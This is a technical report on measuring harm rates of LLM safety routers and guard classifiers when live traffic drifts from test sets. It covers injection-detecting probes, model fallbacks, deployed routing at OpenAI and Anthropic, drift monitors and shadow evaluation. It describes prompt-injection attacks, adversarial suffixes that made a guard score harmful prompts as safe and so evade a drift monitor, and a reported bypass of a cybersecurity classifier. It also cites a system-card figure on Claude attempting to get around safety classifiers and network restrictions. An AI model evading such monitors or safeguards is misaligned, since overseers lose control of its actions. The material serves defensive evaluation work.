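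A model's internal state may carry a stronger signal. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, on the internal states of eight open-weight models to predict whether the latest tool result contains an injection. The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979 on task suites, attacks and agent instructions that were all absent from training. Dong and colleagues chose which layer to read by its score on the same test data, which slightly inflates these figures, but neighbouring layers also carry the signal.

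These scores can't be compared directly with 0.70, because the probes detect exposure to an attack, while the monitor predicts harm. A model that ignores every injection may often be exposed to attacks but never does harm as a result. In one test, Dong and colleagues kept rewriting injections until the injections worked against two of the models. The probes still detected them with an AUROC above 0.99, so a model can show clear internal signs of an attack and still follow the injected instruction.

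The researchers then used the probe to trigger a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning. On difficult AgentDojo settings, this lowered the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B from 47.2 to 2.9 percent. The attacks weren't optimised to fool the probe, so the result doesn't show how well the defence would work against attacks that were. But it suggests that an operator may gain more from helping the chosen model react to an attack than from choosing a different model in advance.

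### Switching models partway through

The router could also decide again after each tool result and hand a suspicious run to a safer model. It can't do this if the operator uses vLLM's lock, which keeps the same model during tool calls. vLLM's *Session-Aware Agentic Routing* (2026) explains that switching models at that point could break the session. With the lock on, the model that the router chose before the attack also has to handle the injected text.

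An evaluator can't tell from a recorded agent run what would have happened if another model had taken over partway through. For a single question, the evaluator can look up another model's answer, because the question is the same whichever model answers it. In an agent run, each action changes what the agent sees next, so after a switch the second model may take an action the first didn't, and the rest of the recording no longer applies.

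In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured how often this happens by branching live runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks. One model worked on a task until it finished or ran out of steps. Gonuguntla then restored the computer to its state 30 or 70 percent of the way through the run and let a different model continue from there. In a control branch, the original model continued from the same point, to show how much runs vary without a switch. The two models were Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-14B.

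After an early switch, the next action differed from the recording in 74 percent of cases when the larger model took over and 77 percent when the smaller one did, compared with 35 and 6 percent in the control branches. The table shows the share of later steps that matched the recording before the first difference, which are the steps a replay could still score correctly.

| Direction of the switch | Timing | Steps still valid after a switch | Steps still valid in the control |
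|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large model | early | 3.2% | 27.3% |
| Small to large model | late | 34.4% | 62.7% |
| Large to small model | early | 8.0% | 73.8% |
| Large to small model | late | 39.4% | 85.8% |

Recordings are imperfect even without a switch. In the control column, the smaller model departed from its own recording in over 90 percent of branches, although Gonuguntla had set the sampling temperature to zero, which should remove most randomness.

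The final outcome flipped between success and failure in 5 of 358 switched branches and in none of the 359 controls. In three of the five, the larger model solved a task that the smaller one had failed, and in the other two, the smaller model failed a task that the larger one had solved. The five flips come from only three tasks, so they are weak evidence of how often switching changes the outcome. The models also solved at most 3 percent of tasks, which left little room for outcomes to change. More capable agents might show many more flips.

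Gonuguntla also tested whether recordings could predict the result of a switch. The prediction was the result of the second model's own complete run on the same task. These predictions were right in 97 to 100 percent of cases, but only because nearly every run failed. They missed all three successes that switching produced and predicted two that didn't happen, so always predicting failure would have been more accurate.

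Bhatti and Vaddina point out that a flip rate of 5 in 358 (1.4 percent) is about as large as the benefit of a perfect early choice on AgentDojo. If harm labels flipped as often, an estimate based on recordings could be wrong by as much as the effect it was meant to measure. Gonuguntla's tasks contained no attacks, so it is unknown whether harm labels flip that often.

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) also studied switches between models during coding tasks, but measured quality and cost, not attacks. It varied what the second model receives: the full record, a summary of it, or only the edited files. This choice could also affect safety, because a full record would pass the injected instruction to the second model, while a summary might leave it out. Bhatti and Vaddina searched for a test of mid-run switching under attack and found none.

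### Relying on a model's own warnings

Some agents flag suspicious instructions, and a system could use these flags to decide when to call a fallback model. On a separate set of recorded attacks, Bhatti and Vaddina found that how often a model flagged injected instructions varied with the wording of the instructions, and that the harm rate of a system built on such flags depended mostly on the fallback model.

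The simulated system let a run continue if the model flagged the injection, since models that flagged it rarely followed it, and handed the task to the fallback if the model flagged nothing. Three of the five models flagged almost nothing, so with them the fallback handled 94 to 98 percent of all tasks. If the fallback handles 96 percent of tasks and does harm on 10 percent of those, the system's harm rate is between 9.6 and 13.6 percent, depending on how the first model behaves on the other 4 percent. If the fallback does harm on half of its tasks, the system's harm rate is at least 48 percent.

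Bhatti and Vaddina calculated these results from recorded runs. They assumed that the flag always comes before any harmful action, but they can't confirm this from the recordings. If some flags come too late, the real system would do more harm than the simulated one. Testing only how often a model flags attacks would miss both this delay and the effect of the fallback, so operators need to run the whole system and count the harm it does.

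## What is known from deployed systems and real user traffic

OpenAI and Anthropic both route some requests for safety in their assistants, ChatGPT and Claude, so they could measure a complete system on real users. Both publish some figures from live traffic, but neither has published a routed system's harm rate on test prompts alongside its harm rate on live requests. No other developer appears to have done so either. The two companies do provide partial comparisons, such as how much a model update helped on tests and in production, and how often a filter diverts users' sessions.

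### ChatGPT's route for sensitive conversations

OpenAI launched GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model for harder problems, and a router that chooses between them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router considers the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training it on live signals, including users switching models, the responses they prefer, and measured correctness. None of these signals measures harm directly. Because the router keeps changing, a test score applies only to the version tested.

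The safety route came later, in September 2025, when OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* described a plan to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI's reason was that reasoning models had followed its safety guidelines more consistently in tests and had better resisted adversarial prompts. Those results are evidence about the models and don't show how often the router recognises distress.

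Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI had begun testing the route. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), he said that the router decides separately for each message and that a switch to another model is temporary. By late October, sensitive requests were going instead to GPT-5 Instant, the fast default model, according to Digitpatrox's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress*. The article quotes a support note in which OpenAI says that GPT-5 Instant now does as well as the reasoning model on such requests. An evaluation of the September route would therefore be of little use for judging the October one, even if the router flagged the same messages.

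None of these announcements gives the share of messages that the router diverts, the share of distressed users it misses, or the harm rate after a switch.

### One model update, on tests and in production

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the October update to GPT-5 Instant with the August version, and gives figures for both test prompts and real traffic. An answer fails if it doesn't fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines for the topic. The test figures come from automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations per topic.

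| Topic | Test failures, August | Test failures, October | Reduction on tests | Estimated reduction in live traffic | Share of live messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% | 0.01% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 3% | 94% | about 80% | 0.03% |

For severe symptoms, the reduction was 24 points larger on the tests than in live traffic. It was about 14 points larger for emotional reliance and 4 points smaller for self-harm.

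The choice of test conversations probably explains part of the larger gaps. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built its tests for severe symptoms and emotional reliance around cases where its existing models did not yet give ideal answers. This especially lowers the old model's score, so a new model has more room to improve than it would on ordinary conversations. The addendum calls these tests "Production Benchmarks" but warns that their error rates don't represent average production traffic.

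The measured improvement also depends on the test set and the definition of failure. On two older sets of self-harm prompts, where only disallowed content counts as a failure, failures fell by 47 and 44 percent, compared with 61 percent. Clinicians who rated answers to difficult conversations found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired answers than with GPT-4o, an older model. They agreed with each other on 71 to 77 percent of ratings.

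OpenAI gives its live figures only as relative reductions, so a 65 percent reduction could mean a fall from 10 percent to 3.5 percent or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent. The live reduction for self-harm also includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced around the same time. Routing may be one of them, since OpenAI was also sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Nobody outside OpenAI can separate the router's effect from the model's.

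Live measurement is difficult mainly because these conversations are so rare. To find 1,000 messages with signs of psychosis or mania by random sampling, an evaluator would have to read about ten million. A detector can find them faster, but at a prevalence of 0.01 percent, one that wrongly flags even 0.01 percent of other messages produces about as many false positives as there are real cases. OpenAI accepts some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases, and warns that its prevalence estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

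### False alarms on Claude traffic

Anthropic's figures from live traffic mostly measure how often its filters interfere with harmless requests. Its Constitutional Classifiers are guard models trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tests the first version on 5,000 conversations sampled at random from free and Pro users of Claude.ai. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The sample has a realistic mix of requests, but the test measures only added refusals. The evidence that the classifiers stop harm comes from a separate set of jailbreak attempts, whose success rate fell from 86 to 4.4 percent.

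The second version is a guard router. Anthropic explains in a post that a low-compute probe checks Claude's internal state during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger combination of classifiers. The system can tolerate many false alarms at the first stage because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. As in RouteGuard, though, no later stage corrects a miss at the first.

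In one month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, this system refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries, which Anthropic describes as an 87 percent drop from the original. The two systems' figures come from different filters, so they don't compare one filter's test and production performance. They also use different measures. The original's figure is an increase in refusals measured on sampled conversations, while the newer figure is a refusal rate for live queries. If a user sends twenty queries in a conversation and the filter refuses one, the refusal rate is 5 percent per query but 100 percent per conversation, so some of the drop could come from the change of unit.

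Even if nobody labels the queries, the live refusal rate is an upper limit on the share of traffic that the filter wrongly refuses, because it counts every refusal. There is no similar limit for the harmful queries that the filter lets through. To look for those, Anthropic had people attack the system for more than 1,700 hours, and they found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) includes only testers who had more than 5 percent of their queries refused, presumably to leave out people who were hardly attacking. These testers aren't a sample of Claude's users, so their success rate can't be combined with the live refusal rate to get a harm rate for deployment.

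### Claude's fallback model

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safety system that routes some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at launch that classifiers flag requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests, and the user is told about the switch. According to an Anthropic help page, the classifiers check every request to Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 also falls back to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity flags, but less often than Fable 5.

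Anthropic's launch tests mainly measured whether the classifiers stop Fable from helping. In its cybersecurity evaluations, which included no attempts to evade the classifiers, Anthropic set the system to block flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus, and Fable made no progress on the tasks. In a test by an outside partner, Fable complied with none of the harmful single-message requests, with or without 30 public jailbreak techniques. A universal jailbreak is an attack that works across many kinds of request. An external bug bounty found none in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

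When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, the user gets an answer from a fallback model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic accordingly states in its system card that Fable 5 performs similarly to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. The harm rate on diverted requests is therefore the fallback model's, as in the simulated system that Bhatti and Vaddina built from agents' own warnings.

Independent benchmarks triggered Fable's fallback much more often than early use did. Anthropic put the share of sessions with a fallback at under 5 percent. The newsletter The Batch collected results from independent testers in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

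| Where the requests came from | Unit | Share diverted or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Early use, reported by Anthropic | sessions | under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, ten mixed tests | tasks | about 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, hard academic questions | questions | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam, long agent tasks | tasks | about 35% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | questions | at least 37% |
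| ProgramBench | tasks | 100% |

The GPQA figure follows from two scores that the testing company Vals AI published. Accuracy was 93.18 percent when Opus answered the refused questions and 55.56 percent when every refusal counted as a failure. The 37.6-point difference must come from questions that the classifiers flagged and Opus then answered correctly.

Most of the questions in these benchmarks are presumably harmless, since they test skill. The classifiers flag so many because the benchmarks contain more science and technical work than ordinary use does. An evaluator who used the 35 percent rate from Agents' Last Exam as a forecast would have expected at least seven times as many fallbacks as Anthropic reported. That rate is uncertain, however. Fable passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6 percent of the diverted ones, so the published overall pass rate of 22.0 percent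 implies that only about 15 percent were diverted.

The comparison with early use is rough for other reasons too. A session counts as diverted if any of its requests triggers a fallback, so the share of requests diverted is probably lower than 5 percent and the gap wider. Anthropic published its figure on launch day, so the data presumably come from use before the general release.

A filter that heavily affects one subject can also have little effect on an average score. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's score on the Vals Index by only 0.22 points, from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. A biology teacher might have found Fable almost unusable, even though a company whose mix of work resembled the index would hardly notice the classifiers.

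Anthropic has changed the route several times since. It sets the classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, so that they miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) introduced another cybersecurity classifier, which blocks a reported bypass in over 99 percent of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but Anthropic didn't say how much more often.

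In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85 percent fewer biology fallbacks across its products in testing, and describes a check that the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research. It gives no miss rate before or after the change. Fable's biology fallback had by then changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, which can change the harm rate on diverted requests even if the classifier flags the same ones. The figure of under 5 percent applies only to the system Anthropic launched in June.

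In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi quotes a passage of the original system card describing a planned safeguard for requests that could help develop frontier AI models. Anthropic intended to limit Fable's answers to these requests by methods such as altering the prompt. It would not have told the user or switched models, so outsiders would have found it hard to count the affected requests. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, and withdrew the plan within 48 hours.

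### How much real prompts change

The companies' figures show how their systems treated live traffic, but not how quickly that traffic changes. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studies this with WildChat, a public collection of a million queries that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. Its framework, LENS, measures how real users' prompts differ and how models perform when they are trained on prompts unlike those they later receive. It does not test routers or safety.

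Seegmiller and Preum grouped the prompts by time, user type or region, and formed 192 pairs, each with a familiar set for training and an unfamiliar set for testing. They fine-tuned three base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 familiar sets, for a total of 81 models. For each pair, they also trained a matched model on prompts from the same source as the test prompts. Both models answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

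MAUVE was one of several scores used to measure the shift itself. It compares how often different kinds of text occur in two sets, and ranges from near 0 for very different sets to near 1 for similar ones. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96.

| What differs between the sets | Pairs | Average MAUVE | Loses to matched model | Beats matched model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
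| Type of user | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

In the main result, the model trained on familiar prompts lost an average of 73 percent of comparisons, which doesn't mean that the quality of its answers fell by 73 percent. In the comparisons across time, two equally good models would each win about 40 percent and tie on the rest. Against that baseline, a model trained on older prompts is only slightly worse than one trained on newer data. The disadvantage tends to grow with the delay between the training data and the prompts. In one example, a model trained on the first months of data lost 53 percent of comparisons on prompts from month 7 and won about 30 percent.

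Across the three groups, a larger measured shift did not reliably mean a larger loss. Prompts from different types of user are more alike than prompts from different times, yet the losses between user types are twice as high. This may be partly because the matched model for time was trained on all earlier prompts as well as new ones, so its training data resembled that of the model it was compared with. Repetition could also help the matched models. Seegmiller and Preum kept the training and test prompts separate, but they found that heavy users often send variations of one template, so a matched model's training data may include near-copies of the test prompts. Bhatti and Vaddina avoided this problem by not splitting attack templates at random. Repetition can't fully explain the losses between user groups, because they were high for nearly every pair.

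In the manual review, later prompts were longer and less casual than earlier ones, with more detailed formatting instructions. Prompts also differed by region, including in language. One example from Paris is in French, although the study was meant to use only English prompts. A router trained on early prompts would face the same changes, but how much they would affect its choice of a safe model is unknown.

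### Harm that logs don't record

An operator's logs contain the actual mix of requests, the share each model answers, and how often each filter triggers. If the operator can sort live requests into the test's categories, it can use these data to reweight the test results by category. To calculate a harm rate, someone must first label the answers.

Operators usually find harmful answers by reviewing what a monitor flags. For example, Anthropic reports in its Claude Opus 5 system card that fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions during internal use involved attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. This figure includes only the attempts that monitoring caught, so the true rate may be higher.

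In the earlier prevalence example, the filter catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests in a million, and reviewers who read only the flagged requests find those 900. With a worse filter they would find 500, and the logs would look safer. To find the harmful requests that the filter missed, reviewers would also have to sample the requests it let through. With the first filter, only about one in 9,800 of those is harmful, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one harmful request.

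Logs also don't show how the other model would have answered. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable's pass rate was 5.2 points lower on diverted tasks than on those it completed alone. The fallback may have caused this gap, or the diverted tasks may have been harder for both models, since the classifiers had picked out mostly scientific ones. We can't tell which without knowing how Fable would have done on those tasks alone.

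The same gap affects safety. When ChatGPT sends a distressed user's message to another model, the log contains that model's answer but not what the original model would have written, so OpenAI can't tell from the log whether the switch prevented any harm. Shadow evaluation, in which a second model answers a copy of the live request without the user seeing the result, could supply the missing answer. In a long conversation, as in an agent run, it would be reliable only up to the first switch.

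## Detecting that traffic has moved away from the test set

Operators can check whether requests have changed using only their logs, but they need labeled answers to check whether the harm rate has changed. Either can change without the other, so an alarm about requests is weak evidence about the harm rate.

### Changed requests and changed harm

Suppose a router's test set is half coding questions and half travel questions, and 1 percent of the answers in each half are harmful. If the coding customers leave, all live requests are about travel. The text of the traffic has changed enormously, but the harm rate is still 1 percent. Now suppose the old mix stays, except that 2 percent of requests are of a new kind, and half of those lead to harmful answers. The harm rate is then

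0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 50% = 1.98%.

It has nearly doubled, although 98 percent of the traffic looks the same as before.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured both situations for LLMs that pick from a fixed list of options, such as the intent behind a customer's message. Routers do a similar job, though the tests did not involve safety. The smaller model was right 78 to 82 percent of the time when the proportions of news topics changed, compared with 73 percent on its usual mix of tasks. Its accuracy fell to 43 percent on exam questions from MMLU. Varshney and colleagues also found that new subjects hurt the performance of the router they tested far less than harder questions did. The WildChat study found no reliable link between the size of a shift and the loss in performance.

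In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) propose estimating how an observed shift affects a model by recreating the shift in labeled data. They tested this on general machine-learning models, not on LLM routers.

The harm rate can also change while the requests stay the same, because a provider may update a model without announcing it. A test of users' requests alone cannot detect such an update. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) repeatedly checked the probabilities that models assign to the first token of an answer and found dozens of unexplained changes across hundreds of commercial endpoints.

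### Comparing the text of requests

An operator can compare live traffic with the test set by training a classifier to tell them apart. The operator takes equal numbers of test prompts and live requests, trains the classifier on some of them, and measures its AUROC on the rest. An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier distinguishes them no better than chance.

This method easily misses a small new category. In the example above, even a classifier that recognises the new kind of request perfectly has an AUROC of only 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.51. Harmless differences, such as longer messages, may also raise the AUROC substantially.

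The classifier's score on its own training data doesn't show whether traffic has shifted. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) trained classifiers of this type on guard models' embeddings to reweight the guards' scores after an alarm. As a control, Leong randomly split prompts from a single source into groups of 300 and 200, so there was no shift to detect. For one guard, the classifier still sorted 94 percent of its training examples correctly, but its AUROC on unseen examples was 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

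Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, describe a monitor that continuously compares incoming requests with a stored reference set. It uses past requests to estimate what has changed, then bets that the next request will show that change more strongly than the reference set does. Winning bets increase a running total, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. With a threshold of 1,000, false alarms should be at least 1,000 requests apart on average, provided the reference set is large enough. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on text and images, including data from an AI system that writes clinical notes, but not on routers or guard models.

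Operators can also directly compare the embeddings of live requests and reference prompts. A common measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, is the average similarity among live requests plus the average similarity among reference prompts, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups. The result is near zero if both groups come from the same distribution. The operator sets the alarm threshold by repeatedly splitting the reference prompts into random groups and recording how large the value gets by chance.

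Leong tested this method with four guard models. It detected all 120 simulated shifts, with a false-alarm rate of 0 to 10 percent on unshifted windows, depending on the guard. But each shifted window contained only shifted prompts. A new category that makes up 2 percent of a window would change the average similarities far less.

An out-of-distribution score avoids this averaging by rating each request separately, for example by its distance to the nearest reference prompts. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a guard system for software built on LLMs, treats a prompt as unfamiliar if its score exceeds a threshold. The test used 1,050 unfamiliar prompts and 954 familiar ones. The researchers later reused 992 jailbreak prompts that the system had correctly flagged, which implies that it caught at least 94 percent of the unfamiliar ones. A larger share of its flags would be false in live traffic, where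 unfamiliar requests are rarer.

Unfamiliar requests are also not necessarily the ones a model gets wrong. Saeed and colleagues used distance from familiar inputs to predict two models' errors, and got AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.50. Scores based on the models' uncertainty reached 0.75 to 0.81. Some unfamiliar inputs were easy, and the models gave confident wrong answers to some questions that resembled familiar ones. A request for harmful instructions worded like an ordinary request would also have a low out-of-distribution score.

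### Watching the router's scores and choices

An operator can monitor the outputs of the router or guard instead of the text of the prompts. Leong's main monitor compares a guard's last 100 or 200 scores with its scores from a reference period. It calculates the share of scores below each value in both sets and takes the largest gap between the two shares (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). If 90 percent of the reference scores but only 60 percent of the recent ones are below 0.2, the statistic is at least 0.3. To set the threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams without a shift and chose a value that only about 3 percent of them ever exceeded.

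Leong then simulated 800 streams, covering four guards and five kinds of shift. In 86.8 percent of them, the monitor raised its first alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. With the shorter window, the alarm came after about 40 requests on average. The other streams all had false alarms, either before the shift or on the matching stream.

These results show that the monitor detects a change in scores, but not that it detects a guard getting worse. The streams switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so a guard that correctly gave the harmful prompts high scores would trigger the alarm. Leong also streamed 22 harmful prompts with suffixes that had made one guard label them safe. That guard's scores stayed close to its scores for harmless prompts, and the monitor missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs. The suffixes mostly failed against a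 second guard, whose scores rose, and the monitor detected the attack in 14 of 40 runs. The sample is small, but the problem is general, since a guard that mistakes harmful prompts for harmless ones gives them similar scores.

Ordinary variety in harmless traffic instead causes false alarms. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless traffic with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent. Setting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6 percent. An operator therefore needs to calibrate the monitor on real traffic rather than on the guard's training data.

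Small shifts are harder to detect. In a simulation, the monitor detected at least 80 percent of shifts only once shifted prompts made up 20 percent of traffic. A cumulative-sum monitor, which adds up small deviations over time, reached that detection rate at 4 percent of traffic, after about 930 requests. But its reliability is uncertain, because two runs on mixed harmless traffic gave false-alarm rates of nearly 100 percent and 6.6 percent, and Leong did not find out why. The new category in the example makes up 2 percent of traffic, which is below the lowest share in the simulation.

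The router's choices can reveal changes that its confidence doesn't. Suppose a router normally sends 80 percent of requests to model A and 20 percent to model B. In a window of 50 requests, the operator expects 40 for A and 10 for B. If the actual counts are 30 and 20, the chi-squared statistic is

(30 − 40)² / 40 + (20 − 10)² / 10 = 12.5.

If traffic has not changed, the statistic for a single window exceeds 3.8 about 5 percent of the time. A monitor that checks many windows needs a higher threshold.

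Saeed and colleagues applied this test to the options their models picked and compared it with monitors of confidence and of embedding distance. Each cell shows the smaller model's percentage, then the larger model's.

| What the monitor tracks | New subject detected | New classes detected | Changed mix of known classes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 98 / 97 | 98 / 94 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 5 |
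| Distance from familiar inputs | 97 / 98 | 98 / 98 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 5 |
| Share of each choice | 97 / 94 | 94 / 98 | 95 / 99 | 6 / 10 |

When only the mix of prompts changes, each prompt still resembles the test prompts and confidence stays the same, so the only thing that changes is how often the router picks each model. A test that compares these frequencies misses any shift that leaves them unchanged. It is useless for a router that always picks the same model, as the tuned router that Bhatti and Vaddina tested on unfamiliar HELM Safety categories nearly always did. The operator of such a router would have to monitor its risk predictions instead.

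### Estimating errors without labels

Some methods are meant to answer the second question, about harm or accuracy, without labels from live traffic. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) train a separate model to estimate how likely a guard's verdict is to be correct. They designed it for services where privacy rules forbid people to read users' requests. They tested it with three guards and 13 safety datasets, each time on a dataset absent from training.

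The estimates are useful for ranking verdicts by reliability. The best fine-tuned estimator had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.78, depending on the guard. With one guard, the 20% of verdicts that the estimator rated most reliable were correct about 37 percentage points more often than the 20% it rated least reliable. An operator could use such a ranking to decide which requests to label first.

The same estimates are poor measures of overall accuracy. Even in the best case, they differed from actual accuracy by about 20 points on average, so a guard with an estimated accuracy of 85 percent might be right only 65 percent of the time. Faulkner and colleagues therefore advise against treating the estimates as accuracy in production.

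*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a monitor meant to raise an alarm only when a shift in the data makes a model perform worse. Its guarantee depends on assumptions about the shift and the correct labels. An operator without labels can't fully check those assumptions, and no one has published a test of D3M on LLM routers.

### Shadow evaluation

Shadow evaluation produces the missing labels. LiteLLM's *Evaluate on Your Traffic* explains how to run a shadow evaluation with the vendor's gateway software, which sits between an application and its models. The operator selects a share of live traffic, 10 percent in LiteLLM's example. For each sampled request, the current model answers the user as usual, and the software sends a copy of the request through the router under evaluation. An LLM judge compares the two answers under random labels, so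 it doesn't know which system wrote each one. The evaluation stops after a set time, seven days by default, or when it has spent its budget.

LiteLLM also offers grades from 1 to 5 against written criteria, because a preference between two answers doesn't show whether either is acceptable. For a safety test, the operator would have to write criteria about harm and count the failing answers for each system.

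LiteLLM's *Public Benchmarks* reports one evaluation on the company's own traffic. The judge, which cost $1.55 to run, preferred the router's answer in 9.8 percent of 143 cases, called a tie in 78.3 percent and preferred the current model's answer in 11.9 percent. LiteLLM summarises this as matching or beating the current model 88.1 percent of the time.

If the 143 responses are independent, the margin of error on 88.1 percent is

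1.96 × √(0.881 × 0.119 / 143) = 5.3 points,

so the true share is probably between 83 and 93 percent. Responses from the same conversation tend to resemble each other, which would widen the range. The router also lost slightly more often than it won, 17 times against 14, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The evaluation supports the claim that the two systems usually perform about equally well on this traffic, in the judge's opinion. It compares quality and doesn't report harm.

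### How much harm a sample can rule out

Even if none of the 143 answers had been harmful, the true harm rate could still be about 2 percent. With a harm rate of p, the chance of getting no harmful answers to n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This chance falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. After n requests with no harmful answers, the 95 percent upper limit on the harm rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 143 requests, that limit is 3/143, or about 2.1 percent.

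To rule out a harm rate of 0.1 percent, an operator needs 3 / 0.001 = 3,000 requests with no harmful answers. A single harmful answer raises the requirement to about 4,700. The system must also be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true harm rate is 0.05 percent, it has only a 22 percent chance of handling 3,000 requests without a harmful answer.

If a router had a harm rate of 3 percent on the test set, its operator would need to label about 2,500 live requests to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 4 percent.

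At LiteLLM's price, judging 3,000 pairs of answers would cost about $33, plus the cost of generating the extra answers. Human labels would cost far more. Collecting the sample also takes time. One production deployment that LiteLLM describes handled 272,876 requests in just under four months, so collecting 3,000 requests from a tenth of its traffic would take almost two weeks. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) proposes testing sampling rates from 1 to 30 percent to find out how much extra computation an operator needs to keep a router useful as conditions change.

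Sampling more heavily from risky requests makes the estimate more precise for the same number of labels. Suppose a guard marks 2 percent of traffic as risky. The harm rate is 4 percent in that group and 0.02 percent in the rest, so overall it is

0.02 × 4% + 0.98 × 0.02% = 0.1%.

A random sample of 3,000 requests would contain about three harmful cases. If the operator instead labeled 700 risky requests and 2,300 others, the sample would contain about 28. After reweighting by traffic share, the estimate of the overall harm rate would be as precise as one from a random sample of about 9,400 requests.

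Oversampling reduces the number of requests needed to measure known risks, but it does little to rule out harm that the guard fails to flag. If all 2,300 ordinary requests turn out harmless, the upper limit on the rate of harm in that group is still 0.13 percent. The operator needs about 3,000 ordinary requests to rule out a rate of 0.1 percent.

### When the judge is wrong about new requests

An automated judge may become less accurate when traffic changes. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), classifiers of jailbreak prompts scored about 8 points lower on datasets left out of training than in ordinary cross-validation. The accuracy of general LLMs also varies. Faulkner and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 ten labeled examples and had it assess guards' verdicts on unfamiliar datasets. On 11 of the 13 datasets, its assessments of one guard were more accurate than trusting every verdict, but for another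 guard this was true on only six. Judges can also disagree on familiar prompts, as the two HELM Safety judges did.

Suppose that in the first example, a judge recognises 90 percent of harmful answers to familiar requests but only 40 percent of harmful answers to the new kind. The true harm rate rises from 1 to 1.98 percent, but the rate measured by the judge rises only from 0.9 to 1.28 percent, so the operator would detect less than half of the increase.

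A small number of human labels can correct the judge's estimate. Suppose the judge calls 1.0 percent of 10,000 live answers harmful. In a random sample of 500, it calls 1.2 percent harmful, but human reviewers call 1.8 percent harmful. The operator adds the difference of 0.6 percentage points to the judge's overall figure and gets 1.6 percent. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines human and model-made labels in a continuous monitor. The paper did not test safety, but on question-answering tasks this led to earlier alarms, and more accurate labeling models gave tighter limits on the error rate.

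If the new kind of request makes up 2 percent of traffic, a random sample of 500 contains only about ten examples, too few to measure the judge's errors on them. An operator can use out-of-distribution scores to find more examples for the reviewers, then reweight the results in the same way.

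## Correcting the score or the router

An operator who learns that traffic has changed can recalculate the test score for the new traffic or change the router. Recalculating takes little work if the test set covers every kind of live request. Changing the router usually requires newly labeled requests.

### Reweighting the test score

Importance weighting counts each test prompt more or less heavily, depending on how common its kind is in live traffic. The weight of a prompt x is

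w(x) = (share of live requests like x) / (share of test prompts like x).

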